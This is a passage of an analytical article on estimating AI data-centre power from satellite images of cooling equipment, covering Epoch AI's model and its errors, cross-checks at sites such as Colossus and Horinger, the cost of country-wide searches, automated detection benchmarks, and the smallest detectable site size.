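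Mistakes in counting and measuring usually matter less. Missing one chiller in a row of a hundred lowers the estimate by 1 per cent. The estimate is more sensitive to errors in fan diameter, because the amount of air a fan moves depends on its area. If capacity rises in proportion to that area, misjudging the width of a 5.5-metre fan by one pixel changes the estimate by about 11 per cent at a resolution of 30 centimetres and by nearly 20 per cent at 50 centimetres.

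### The wrong model for Fairwater

The largest known error came from the first of the five steps. Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. It considered this unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the building used air-cooled condensers.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the site at 400 MW. If that is right, the first estimate was almost four times too high, far beyond the factor of 1.4. The building's 172 fans would then average about 2.3 MW each, compared with 15 MW for the slightly smaller fans on Google's towers in Omaha. Applying 2.3 MW per fan to Omaha would give a figure much too low, with its 14 fans removing only about 33 MW of heat.

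Epoch AI caught the error because the result was absurd. A wrong model that doubled the estimate might have seemed plausible. Epoch AI could then have found the error only with a permit, a photograph from the side or another estimate of the site's power.

### Checks against chips, turbines and substations

Epoch AI trusts an estimate based on chips more than one based on cooling, but it seldom knows how many chips a site has. When it does, it uses this formula:

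IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

The IT overhead covers equipment other than the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. Epoch AI used the two methods together for Colossus 2. The data centre's owner described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" in its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Epoch AI took the 210 MW to mean the power of the servers alone. Multiplying it by 1.14 gives 239 MW, the IT power that Epoch AI lists for October 2025, and Epoch AI found the cooling equipment in the satellite image consistent with that figure. If the site still had only the 121 chillers counted in September, each served about 2 MW of IT power.

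By June 2026 the site was several times larger, and Epoch AI had three estimates to compare. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. The S-1 implied at least 830 MW of server power, or about 946 MW of IT power after multiplying by the overhead of 1.14. These estimates of IT power are within about 11 per cent of one another, and Epoch AI concluded from their agreement that the company had finished its planned expansion on time.

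Cooling estimates can also test a company's claims, because a site can't run for long at more power than its cooling can handle. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* compared the claim of a gigawatt with satellite imagery that suggested only 350 MW of cooling. Even if the true cooling capacity were twice that estimate, it would be 700 MW, still below the claimed gigawatt.

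The evidence from the first Colossus site is less precise. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, and considers this consistent with the published figure of 300 MW, but a range this wide would also have been consistent with many other figures.

The 300 MW also covers only electricity from the grid. The local utility said in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 8 MW through one substation and 142 MW through another. xAI had asked for 150 MW more, and a third substation was being built to supply it. The Federation had estimated the third substation's capacity at about 150 MW by comparing its size with the second's, so the size of a substation can also give a rough estimate of power. Cleanview adds roughly 198 MW from the site's 12 gas turbines, for a total of about 500 MW. Epoch AI now lists 340 MW of IT power for the site.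 At a peak PUE of 1.4, that would need 476 MW, more than the grid connection alone could supply but just within the total.

More evidence is available for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene than for most sites. Epoch AI compared six estimates of one building's total facility power, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

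The highest of the six estimates is 37 per cent above the lowest. This is a fairly narrow range for such different kinds of sources, but across eight buildings the difference is about 400 MW, as much as ChinaTalk's figure for the whole of Fairwater. Imprecise models may not be the only cause of the spread. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the American Stargate sites, notes that the sites' power capacities have not been reported consistently, so some reports may have confused IT power with total facility power.

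### Installed capacity and actual use

The model estimates only capacity, which is how much power a site's computers could draw if the cooling ran at its limit. Actual use can be well below that because operators size the cooling for the hottest day, often add spare units, and may install it months before the racks are full. Chips also draw less power when they have little to do. The Federation advises readers to treat the results as approximations of capacity rather than measurements of energy use.

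A study of electricity use gives an idea of the gap. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, compiled data on 403 large American sites that operated between May 2024 and April 2025. The average site had a total facility power capacity of 39.9 MW. If all of them had run at full capacity for a year, they would have used:

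403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours = about 141 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Guidi and colleagues estimate that the sites use about 82 TWh in their central scenario, which assumes that sites draw 58 per cent of their capacity on average. Their other scenarios range from 48 to 70 per cent. The 58 per cent figure comes from modelling and a check based on PUE, not from electricity meters. The sample also includes many ordinary cloud data centres, and a site that trains AI models day and night may run closer to its limit. Still, treating capacity as consumption would overstate these sites' electricity use by about 70 per cent in the central scenario.

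The study also reports an average power density of about 1,600 watts per square metre of floor, which Guidi and colleagues use only as a broad check on their own figures. Multiplying a building's floor area by this average would give a simpler estimate of capacity, without identifying or counting fans, but they note that newer AI buildings can be much denser than earlier cloud buildings. The cooling model avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the building.

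### Horinger, a site without permits

Most of the sites so far are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits, so a Chinese site is a harder test. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) describes Epoch AI's analysis of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, so an estimate from floor area would have given much the same power for all of them. But the images showed far fewer cooling towers in the northern zone than in the other two. One building there had three towers and several small chillers on its roof, and a second had no discernible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left them out of the estimate. For four buildings in the other zones, which looked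 complete and had dense cooling, the model gave a total of 286 MW of IT power.

Cottier and Bye call the cooling model their primary method, and Epoch AI also applies it where it has no regulatory filings to work from. Epoch AI lists such filings among its evidence for Google's Omaha site, but its *Huawei Horinger* instead lists satellite imagery, the cooling model, company disclosures, and data on the availability and efficiency of chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which gives 221 MW for another campus in the same region, lists neither regulatory filings nor company disclosures.

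Epoch AI used other sources as well as satellite images. Huawei's documents indicated that the campus uses servers designed mainly for large AI models, and a local government announcement helped Epoch AI estimate when the fourth building would open. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio* therefore goes slightly too far when it describes the method as relying only on what is visible from above.

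Epoch AI also multiplied the buildings' 286 MW capacity by the reported share of racks in use, about 76 per cent, which reduced its power estimate to 216 MW. That share is for the whole Horinger New Area, the district around the campus, and Huawei's own buildings may be fuller or emptier. Only three of the four buildings were running in early November, with an estimated 170 MW between them. A news report could therefore give three figures for the same site: 286 MW for what the cooling could support, 216 MW for what the racks would probably draw once all four buildings were open, or 170 MW for what was already running.

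According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI also compared its cooling estimate of 286 MW with the capacities of the substation, 304 MW, and the backup generators, 230 MW. The estimate lies between them, but Xataka doesn't specify whether these figures are for IT power or total facility power. If the substation has to supply everything in the four buildings, it couldn't support 286 MW of IT power, which would need 343 MW even at a peak PUE of 1.2. It could just support 216 MW of IT power, which would need 302 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, so the check would favour the lower estimate.

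These comparisons make a gross error unlikely, but none is a ground truth like the Omaha permit. If Epoch AI had confused two types of cooling equipment at Horinger, as it did at Fairwater, it would have had fewer documents to help it find the mistake. Computing capacity is even more uncertain, because it also depends on which chips Huawei installed and when. Cottier and Bye estimate that the three working buildings have the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

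## Can satellite images find unannounced data centres?

Cooling equipment can help to estimate a site's power only once someone knows where the site is. How hard the site is to find depends on what the analyst already knows. Epoch AI knew the location of Google's buildings in Omaha and only needed to measure them. For Amazon's buildings in Mississippi, it knew the county and had to locate the buildings within it. Someone who wants to know whether a country has any unannounced data centres has to search the whole country. People who seem to disagree about what satellites can do are often talking about different tasks, such as measuring a known site, locating one within a county or searching a whole country.

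### Locating a site from the name of a county

The New York Times led Epoch AI to Amazon's buildings in Madison County. Epoch AI spotted the cleared land in Google Earth and used a sharper commercial image to compare the site with Amazon's campus in Indiana.

Epoch AI narrowed its search using two facts from outside the images, the county and the company. Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometres, roughly a five-thousandth of the United States, so knowing the county ruled out nearly all the ground that Epoch AI might otherwise have had to look at. Knowing that the company was Amazon narrowed down what the buildings should look like. Cleared land and a familiar building design mattered more than cooling equipment, which can't have helped much because standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the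 Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains that the group focuses on cooling because it is a useful clue to power consumption, which is a reason to study it when measuring a site.

Most of Epoch AI's leads are public, so "hidden" in that headline is a little strong. The leads come from company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media posts and Epoch AI's own earlier list of GPU clusters, which already contained the Stargate campus in Abilene. When a search of published images fails, Epoch AI uses AI tools to look for documents, such as building permits, which often contain a more precise address.

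Epoch AI has also found sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, it discovered sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Prometheus combines weatherproof tents, rented facilities and Meta's traditional buildings, according to Epoch AI notes quoted by 404 Media, so no single building shape would have identified it. The accidental finds show that an analyst can recognise a data centre that nobody has pointed out. But the analyst was already looking at a business park where data centres cluster, and the owners may not have kept the sites secret, even though they were new to Epoch AI.

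Other researchers start from addresses and use images only as a check. Guidi and colleagues matched the addresses of large American data centres to a map of over 64 million building outlines, then looked at aerial and satellite images to make sure each point fell on a plausible building. This method can still fail if the address belongs to another building on the same campus or the site is too new to appear in the images.

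### Searching without a clue

The Federation of American Scientists judges that optical imagery is "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Its reasons are that recent sharp images are harder to get than old ones, a finished site changes little from month to month, and even the largest data halls may be too generic to recognise for someone who doesn't already know where they are. A government with a budget or its own satellites can get recent images more easily, but it still faces the problem of recognising generic buildings.

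This judgement is about searching, so it doesn't conflict with what Epoch AI did in Madison County or with its statement that cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. An analyst can apply that test only after locating a building, and most of the work in a search is locating the right one.

The Federation reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type and their power consumption from them. Epoch AI's cooling model has since made power consumption easier to estimate, but it doesn't help anyone find a site.

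Some writers on AI agreements have been more hopeful about searching. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that remote sensing can detect potential undeclared data centres by their visual, infrared and other electromagnetic signatures. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to evaluate what states have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because an agency evaluating a state's own report already has a list of places to examine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) claims more modestly that images could help to identify hidden data centres, especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites. A suspect site also gives searchers a place to start, and is often a better clue than the name of a county.

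### What Epoch AI's database leaves out

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The corresponding interval for the share missing from the database is 21 to 70 per cent.

When the database opened in November 2025 with just over a dozen sites, its estimated coverage was 15 per cent, 404 Media reported at the time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 per cent across 86 sites for September 2026, and Epoch AI later listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. Coverage rose because Epoch AI put more work into finding and studying data centres, so the percentage reflects effort as well as how visible the sites are.

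The world total in this calculation comes from chip sales, which Epoch AI estimates from financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI has therefore counted the missing chips but not assigned them to a site in its database. Chips that never appear in such reports would be missing from the total too.

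Much of the gap comes from Epoch AI's rules for what to include. With some exceptions, Epoch AI includes only data centres that start operating in 2024 or later, and it prioritises those with the most computing capacity. An AI cluster in an older building or a small new one can be missing from its data even if the owner advertises the address.

Ownership figures also suggest that a good part of the missing capacity belongs to familiar companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If that share still held a year later, the five would own 25 of the 54 percentage points missing from the database, even if every chip in the database were theirs. Some of those chips belong to others, such as xAI and Huawei, so the five would own more of the missing part. The calculation uses central estimates,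 and it would fail if true coverage were near the top of its range.

A site can be missing from a database without being hidden, as China shows. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, lists only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes this to the limits of what people can verify from open sources. Yet Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a count by a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, which found that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024. Most of these are absent from Epoch AI's list, although the institute counted them. They can't account for most of the missing 54 per cent, because Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

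So the 46 per cent isn't a detection rate. To measure one, a tester would have to give analysts an area containing data centres that only the tester knows about, then count how many of them the analysts found and how many other buildings they mistook for data centres.

### Construction sites and finished buildings

A data centre is easiest to notice during construction. Workers strip a large area of ground, lay foundations, raise a steel frame and close the roof, and each step changes the site's appearance in satellite images.

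The Federation used a series of satellite images taken during construction of the Ajman data centre to check the developer's claims about progress. The developer, Khazna, announced the project on 15 October 2024 and said, correctly, that it had broken ground. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground on the eastern side. The Federation concludes that the steel could not have been complete.

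That image was taken 18 days before the statement, and the Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Later images are much stronger evidence. If the term refers to the metal framework visible on top of the foundations, the framework was only nearing completion in August, four months after the announcement, and the eastern end of the building still had exposed foundations.

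Khazna also postponed the site's opening. In October 2024 it expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was giving December 2026 for an "initial project phase", which the Federation finds much more realistic. An analyst with satellite images could have doubted the first date well before it passed.

The Federation already knew where to look, so all of this is measurement rather than searching. The earliest image in the series is better evidence about searching. It shows the site in May 2024, five months before the announcement, as two fenced construction yards with vehicles, materials and some white storage units, between a housing development and a power station. The construction was plainly visible, but nothing in the image identified it as a data centre.

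Free satellite images can show land being cleared at a known data centre, but clearing alone doesn't show that a new site is a data centre. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used Sentinel-2 images to track a vegetation index at known data centres. The index compares reflected red and near-infrared light, and falls when builders clear green land. The study found a break in the index linked to construction at 19 sites between 2020 and 2025, and a substantial loss of vegetation at 14. A new housing estate or warehouse would cause a similar drop. The index could also miss a data centre in a desert, such as Ajman, where there is little vegetation to lose, or one in a converted building, such as xAI's first Colossus site, which may need hardly any clearing.

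Once a site is complete, there is much less to see. The Federation notes that the visible signs of activity may be limited to vehicles, which only show that staff are probably there. At Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch AI judged one building operational because its structure was complete and some of its cooling-tower fans showed coloured motion artefacts. Often even that evidence is lacking. At the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI saw that one building had all its chillers and lacked only its roof, and forecast from the pace of earlier buildings that it would be running by the end of 2026.

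An unannounced data centre is easier to find from a series of images taken during construction, because they show a clear change. An analyst who first looks at the area after the work has ended has to recognise the data centre by its equipment alone.

### The price of one pass over a country

The table shows the minimum cost of buying sharp images of an entire country once, based on the lowest commercial price the Federation quotes, roughly $15 per square kilometre. It also shows how long an analyst would need to look at all of them, assuming ten seconds per square kilometre. That is fast, because at a resolution of 30 centimetres a square kilometre contains about 11 million pixels, more than a 4K screen can display at once.

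| Area | Size in km² | One pass at $15 per km² | Viewing time at 10 seconds per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison County | 1,900 | $28,500 | 5 hours |
| United Arab Emirates | 84,000 | $1.3 million | 230 hours |
| France | 550,000 | $8.3 million | 1,500 hours |
| China | 9.6 million | $144 million | 27,000 hours |

One person could search satellite images of Madison County in a day. Searching China would take one analyst about 13 years of full-time work, or a team of 50 about three months.

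The real cost would be higher. Prices vary with resolution and provider, and the cheapest images may not be sharp enough to show small fans. The buyer would also have to reorder images of some areas because of cloud. A single pass shows each site at only one stage. Yearly passes would capture any site that takes 18 months to build at least once during construction, but imaging China again would cost another $144 million each year.

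The largest omission is probably analysts' time. An analyst can dismiss a forest in ten seconds, but an industrial district full of large flat roofs takes much longer. Every plausible building then needs a closer look, older images and perhaps a search for permits or company statements. The Federation calls image analysis "a complicated art", and its author is a trained analyst with years of experience. Training more analysts takes longer than buying more images, which a country can do within weeks.

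Checking free images first would reduce the cost, because most of China is mountain, desert or farmland, and free images can rule out much of that land. If they narrowed the search to 1 per cent of the country, sharp images of that 1 per cent would cost about $1.4 million. It is still unclear whether free images can rule out the other 99 per cent without also ruling out the data centres.

### Automated detection

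Software could do that first pass, but the Federation describes the practical use of automated data centre detection as "primarily conceptual at present". It names two obstacles: the software would need a great many training images, and it would have to tell data centres from other industrial buildings.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well seven AI models could sort satellite image tiles by type of facility. It used 18,756 tiles from around the world, each 600 metres square and centred on a piece of infrastructure that volunteers had labelled in OpenStreetMap. The tiles combine Sentinel-2 images with radar data at a resolution of 10 metres. Training and test tiles came from separate blocks of land 200 kilometres across, so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising a neighbourhood.

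The best model reached an F1 score of 77.6 per cent on data centres. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of tiles labelled "data centre" that really contain one, and recall is the share of data centres that receive the right label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, both would be 77.6 per cent. About 22 in every 100 tiles the model labelled as data centres would then be something else, and it would miss about 22 in every 100 real ones.

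That is a good result for images in which a whole data hall may be only a few pixels wide. Data centres were the third easiest type to classify, after airports and railway stations. The winning model, DINOv3, was trained on ordinary web photographs rather than satellite images. With only 30 per cent of the training tiles, its average F1 across all types fell from 57.9 to 52.5 per cent, so a shortage of labelled examples may be less of an obstacle than the Federation feared.

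The second obstacle remains, because every tile had a facility at its centre and the model only had to decide which of 13 types it was. The other types included solar farms, storage tanks and sewage works, but not warehouses or factories, the buildings that people most easily mistake for data centres. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) finds that software can detect large warehouse halls fairly easily in Sentinel-2 images because of their size. A search program would therefore find many large buildings and then have to work out which were data centres.

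The benchmark also doesn't show how small a data centre the models can recognise. Facilities had to cover at least one pixel, or 100 square metres, to be included, but data centres of all sizes share a single score. The labels don't separate AI data centres from ordinary ones either. The models were much worse at recognising substations, which analysts use to confirm that a building is a data centre. No model scored above 39 per cent on transmission or distribution substations, partly because the two types look nearly identical at 10-metre resolution and volunteers often confuse them too.

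Automated searches of whole countries work for some other objects. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) used software to map commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines worldwide. Trase, which tracks the supply chains of farm commodities, started from 321 confirmed soy facilities in Brazil and obtained a list of 4,200 locations. Both projects needed an extra step to remove false alarms, which *Global Renewables Watch* describes as labour-intensive. A solar farm also looks more distinctive than a large shed with equipment around it.

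Whether such a search is practical for data centres depends on the false alarm rate. China would fill about 27 million tiles of the size that Guthrie and colleagues used. If software wrongly flagged one tile in a thousand, there would be about 27,000 false alarms to check. If each check required a $300 sharp image and 15 minutes of work, checking them all would cost $8 million and take one analyst a little over three years, far less than a full pass with sharp images. At one tile in a hundred, it would cost $80 million and take 33 years. These rates are assumptions, because a test made up entirely of infrastructure can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm over ordinary towns and industrial estates.

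A government could probably afford the first search and possibly the second. Data centres that the software missed would be a bigger problem, because analysts would order sharp images only of the tiles it had flagged.

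## At what size do the cooling signatures disappear?

A search is more likely to miss a small data centre than a large one, because a small one has less cooling equipment and more buildings resemble it. Koopmanschap and Barten give the lowest published limit for satellite images, 10 MW. The figure comes from a test that included only four sites under 10 MW and from an argument about which cooling equipment builders choose. No published measurement shows that detection fails at that size.

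### Where the 10 MW figure comes from

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is software for recognising data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of its test results, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below 10 MW. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

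The sample therefore had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so a true limit of 4 MW would fit the results as well as one of 10 MW. The limit might be even higher, since Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the size of the smallest site the software recognised. If that site was 40 MW, the limit could be anywhere from 3.2 to 40 MW.

Four misses are also too few to show that such sites are undetectable. Software that recognised half of all sites this small would miss all four about once in 16 tries. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the software mistook other buildings for data centres. Without that number, a perfect score above 10 MW means little, because a program that labelled every large building a data centre would achieve the same score.

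Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge most of this. They write that their analysis shows detection is possible at about 10 MW, but not how small a detectable site can be. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect. However, they conclude that detection gets sharply worse below this size, which is a stronger claim than their caveat allows.

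The 10 MW limit is a round number partly because the comparison uses only four site sizes, of about 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 MW. A limit of 4 MW and a limit of 30 MW would both be rounded to 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten's argument about equipment is better than the test, because it explains why a site's appearance would change. Citing SemiAnalysis and an engineering course, they say that arrays of tall cooling towers on the ground make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. At 1 MW, reference designs from the equipment makers Vertiv and Schneider Electric use air-cooled chillers and no towers. A site that shrinks from 10 to 1 MW would therefore lose its most recognisable equipment.

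But that only works for sites that would have had towers to begin with. A 10 MW site could use air-cooled chillers, as OpenAI's campus in Abilene does and Colossus 2 did in its first months, both at a far larger scale. Then the type of equipment would be the same at 100, 10 and 1 MW, and only the number of units would change.

Koopmanschap and Barten also state the limit as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but this is only a rough conversion from 10 MW. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, which is roughly 8,300 for 10 MW. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or 8,400 per 10 MW, and projects nearly 23,000 per 10 MW there in 2028. A limit in megawatts is more stable than one in chips because cooling equipment depends on power.

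### What the higher limits refer to

The higher figures from the Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI don't contradict the 10 MW figure, because neither is an estimate of the smallest site an image can reveal.

The Federation set the lower end of its study at 50 to 100 MW. It explains that sites of that size cover tens to hundreds of football fields and are easier to see in public images. Smaller data centres may occupy part of an existing building in a city or on an industrial estate, and may lack the features that analysts look for. Detection is therefore likely to be harder below 50 MW, but the Federation didn't test any smaller sites to measure how much harder.

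Epoch AI's warning about sites under 100 MW is more about learning that a site exists than about recognising it in an image. It appears in a passage on data centres that no news story, rumour or existing database mentions. Large sites are easier to see in satellite images and also get more press coverage. A 60 MW site could therefore be missing from Epoch AI's database even if an analyst would recognise it at once in the right image.

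Epoch AI's database can't settle the question either, because most of its sites are large. The 99 sites in its latest count have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. They average about 160 MW, sixteen times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to start failing.

Scher and Thiergart come closest to an independent opinion on small sites, but they base it on electricity demand rather than cooling. They judge that the 6 MW needed by 5,000 H100s, about the demand of 5,500 American homes, is too small to reveal a secret data centre. They chose 5,000 chips because several clusters of that size might work together on one training run, so the figure is an example and not a limit they found.

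### Cooling equipment from 1,000 MW down to 1 MW

The table shows roughly how much equipment a site needs at four sizes. It assumes that the cooling has to remove 1.2 MW of heat for every megawatt of IT power, and that total facility power is 1.4 times IT power.

Each row of the table assumes a different unit size. For cooling towers, the range comes from Omaha, where each fan handles 15 MW of heat according to Epoch AI's model, or 5.6 MW based on the IT power that Epoch AI lists. For dry coolers, the table uses 2.3 MW per fan, based on a 400 MW estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site. Air-cooled chillers range from those with 300 tons of cooling each, about 1 MW of heat, to the larger ones at Colossus 2, which served about 2 MW of IT power each.

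A container may hold from 0.1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for a 12-metre module, to about 1 MW if filled with the densest racks. The generators are illustrative 2.5 MW units, with enough of them to power the whole site. The substations are the size of the 150 MW one at the first Colossus site.

| Equipment | 1,000 MW | 100 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-tower fans, 5.5 m wide | 80 to 180 | 8 to 18 | 1 or 2 | One fan about 2 m wide |
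| Dry-cooler fans, 6.1 m wide | about 520 | about 52 | about 5 | 1, or several smaller ones |
| Air-cooled chillers | 500 to 1,100 | 50 to 110 | 5 to 11 | 1 or 2 |
| Containers, if the site uses them | 1,000 to 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 100 | 1 to 10 |
| Backup generators | about 560 | about 56 | about 6 | 1 |
| Substation | about nine large ones | one large one | a small one, or a share of the utility's | none, only a transformer |

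The builder of a real 10 MW site would probably install several smaller towers rather than rely on a single huge fan, and would want a spare, so there would be more fans and each would be narrower. The operator of a large site may also leave out many of the generators.

Most rows shrink in proportion to the site, but the substation doesn't. A 100 MW site needs a large substation of its own, while a 10 MW site may not need a new one. The Federation reports that the smaller of the first Colossus site's two early supplies, 8 MW, came from an existing local utility substation. An analyst who looked only for new substations would have had no reason to notice this supply.

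### Too small to see or too common to recognise

As a site shrinks, its cooling equipment can stop being useful for detection, either because the units become too small for the image to resolve or because they remain visible but no longer distinguish the building from its neighbours.

In a sharp image, individual cooling units remain visible even at small sites. An air-cooled chiller covers as many pixels alone as in a row of a hundred. A builder who needs less cooling buys fewer chillers, and chooses a smaller model only when a single standard one would provide more cooling than the site needs. Cooling-tower fans get narrower as capacity falls, but slowly, because the heat a fan can remove depends on its area. A tower with a twelfth of the capacity needs a fan between a quarter and a third as wide. A 1 MW site would need a fan about 2 metres across, which is still seven pixels wide at 30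 centimetres per pixel and four at 50.

An analyst with a 30-centimetre image could see the cooling equipment of a 10 MW site and, in most cases, of a 1 MW site. As sites get smaller, though, the analyst loses the reason to think that the equipment belongs to a data centre, because a building with one chiller is not unusual in the way that a building with fifty is.

In free Sentinel-2 images, each pixel covers 100 square metres. The five to eleven chillers of a 10 MW site cover 140 to 320 square metres, or about one to three pixels. Five of Fairwater's wide fans would fill two pixels, and a single Omaha fan would fill about a third of one. Larger sites stand out only because their equipment covers more area. The 50 to 110 chillers of a 100 MW site would cover 14 to 32 pixels, or more if the gaps between them are counted, and might show up as a grey strip beside a pale roof.

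A search that starts with free images can therefore miss a 10 MW site at the first step because its cooling equipment is too small to see. Even if the site passes that step, the sharp image may not confirm that it is an AI data centre, because the equipment looks ordinary.

Some older evidence suggests that even large cooling equipment can be hard to distinguish from other structures. *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (2021) trained a neural network to identify how thermal power stations are cooled. It identified once-through cooling, which needs a river or the sea nearby, with 99 per cent accuracy. For mechanical-draft towers, the fan-driven kind that data centres use, accuracy was only 70 per cent, which the paper attributes to their resemblance to other buildings and structures. That figure is rough, because the dataset had only 22 power stations with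 such towers. Picking out one small tower in a city is a harder task, since every image in the study showed a known power station and the network only had to choose among four types of cooling.

### Which other buildings have this much cooling?

A site with 10 MW of IT power needs about 12 MW of cooling, or 3,400 tons of refrigeration. Whether that stands out depends on how many other buildings have as much cooling.

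Koopmanschap and Barten cite the U.S. Energy Information Administration's 2018 survey of commercial buildings, in which 43 per cent of buildings with more than about 18,500 square metres of floor space had cooling towers, compared with only 3 per cent of smaller ones. They conclude that an array of towers beside a building of only 2,000 square metres, the size they give for a 10 MW data centre, is an anomaly.

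A cooling tower on a small building is a sensible clue, but a weaker one than the percentages suggest. Small buildings far outnumber large ones, and the 3 per cent with towers amount to 30,000 in every million. Most of these towers must be much smaller than a data centre's, because small offices and shops don't have 12 MW of heat to remove. The size of the towers, rather than their presence, would therefore identify the data centre.

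Floor area gives a rough estimate of a building's cooling capacity, which the survey percentages don't include. Suppose an office needs 100 watts of cooling per square metre, and a hospital or shopping centre 150. An office of 18,500 square metres then needs nearly 2 MW, about as much as a data centre with 1.5 MW of IT power. Only very large buildings would need 12 MW (an office of 120,000 square metres, or a hospital or shopping centre of 80,000), but big cities have them.

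A 40-storey office tower with 120,000 square metres of floor covers only 3,000 square metres of ground, not much more than the data centre's 2,000. From directly above, both look like small buildings with a surprising amount of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison doesn't work for tall buildings, because the survey sorts buildings by floor area, whereas a satellite image shows the ground they cover. However, a 40-storey tower casts a long shadow, and an analyst who could see it would rarely mistake the tower for a data hall. A hospital campus spreads its 80,000 square metres of floor over several buildings, which may share one cooling plant in a separate low building with few windows. That plant building could easily pass for a small data centre.

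Factories and cold stores are harder to rule out by shape, because they too can be low, wide and windowless. Cold stores also often release their heat through evaporative condensers, which look much like cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten list buildings whose steady power demand resembles that of a data centre. At 1 MW these include cold stores, supermarkets, hotels and telephone exchanges. At 10 MW they are smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and the largest hospital and university campuses. Not all of that power ends up in a visible cooling plant, but the comparison is still useful for cooling, because the 1 MW buildings are found in every town, while a map or company register will usually identify the 10 MW sites.

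Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI data centres even at sizes well above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW on average, and individual sites of up to 500 MW. For a site made of containers, mines are probably a bigger source of confusion than any hospital, and the confusion persists even at 100 MW.

Ordinary data centres also resemble AI ones at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, which estimates that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Lowering the threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW therefore multiplies the number of data centres by about 8 to 90. These counts cover labelled data centres from before most of the AI building boom and probably omit many in China, so the true numbers are likely to be higher.

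### A hundred data centres among 100,000 similar buildings

The number of similar buildings matters so much because even a good test produces false alarms. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings with a similar amount of cooling, and 100 of them are AI data centres. A test recognises 95 per cent of the data centres and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings.

Data centres found: 100 × 0.95 = 95

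False alarms: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

About 9 per cent of the flagged buildings (95 of 1,094) are data centres, even though the test seemed almost perfect.

These numbers are made up, but 100,000 is a realistic order of magnitude for sites of about 1 MW. The United States has several million commercial buildings, and according to the same American survey, 3 per cent of them have central chillers, or 30,000 per million. Not all of these chillers are outdoors, and many of the plants are too small or too large for a 1 MW data centre.

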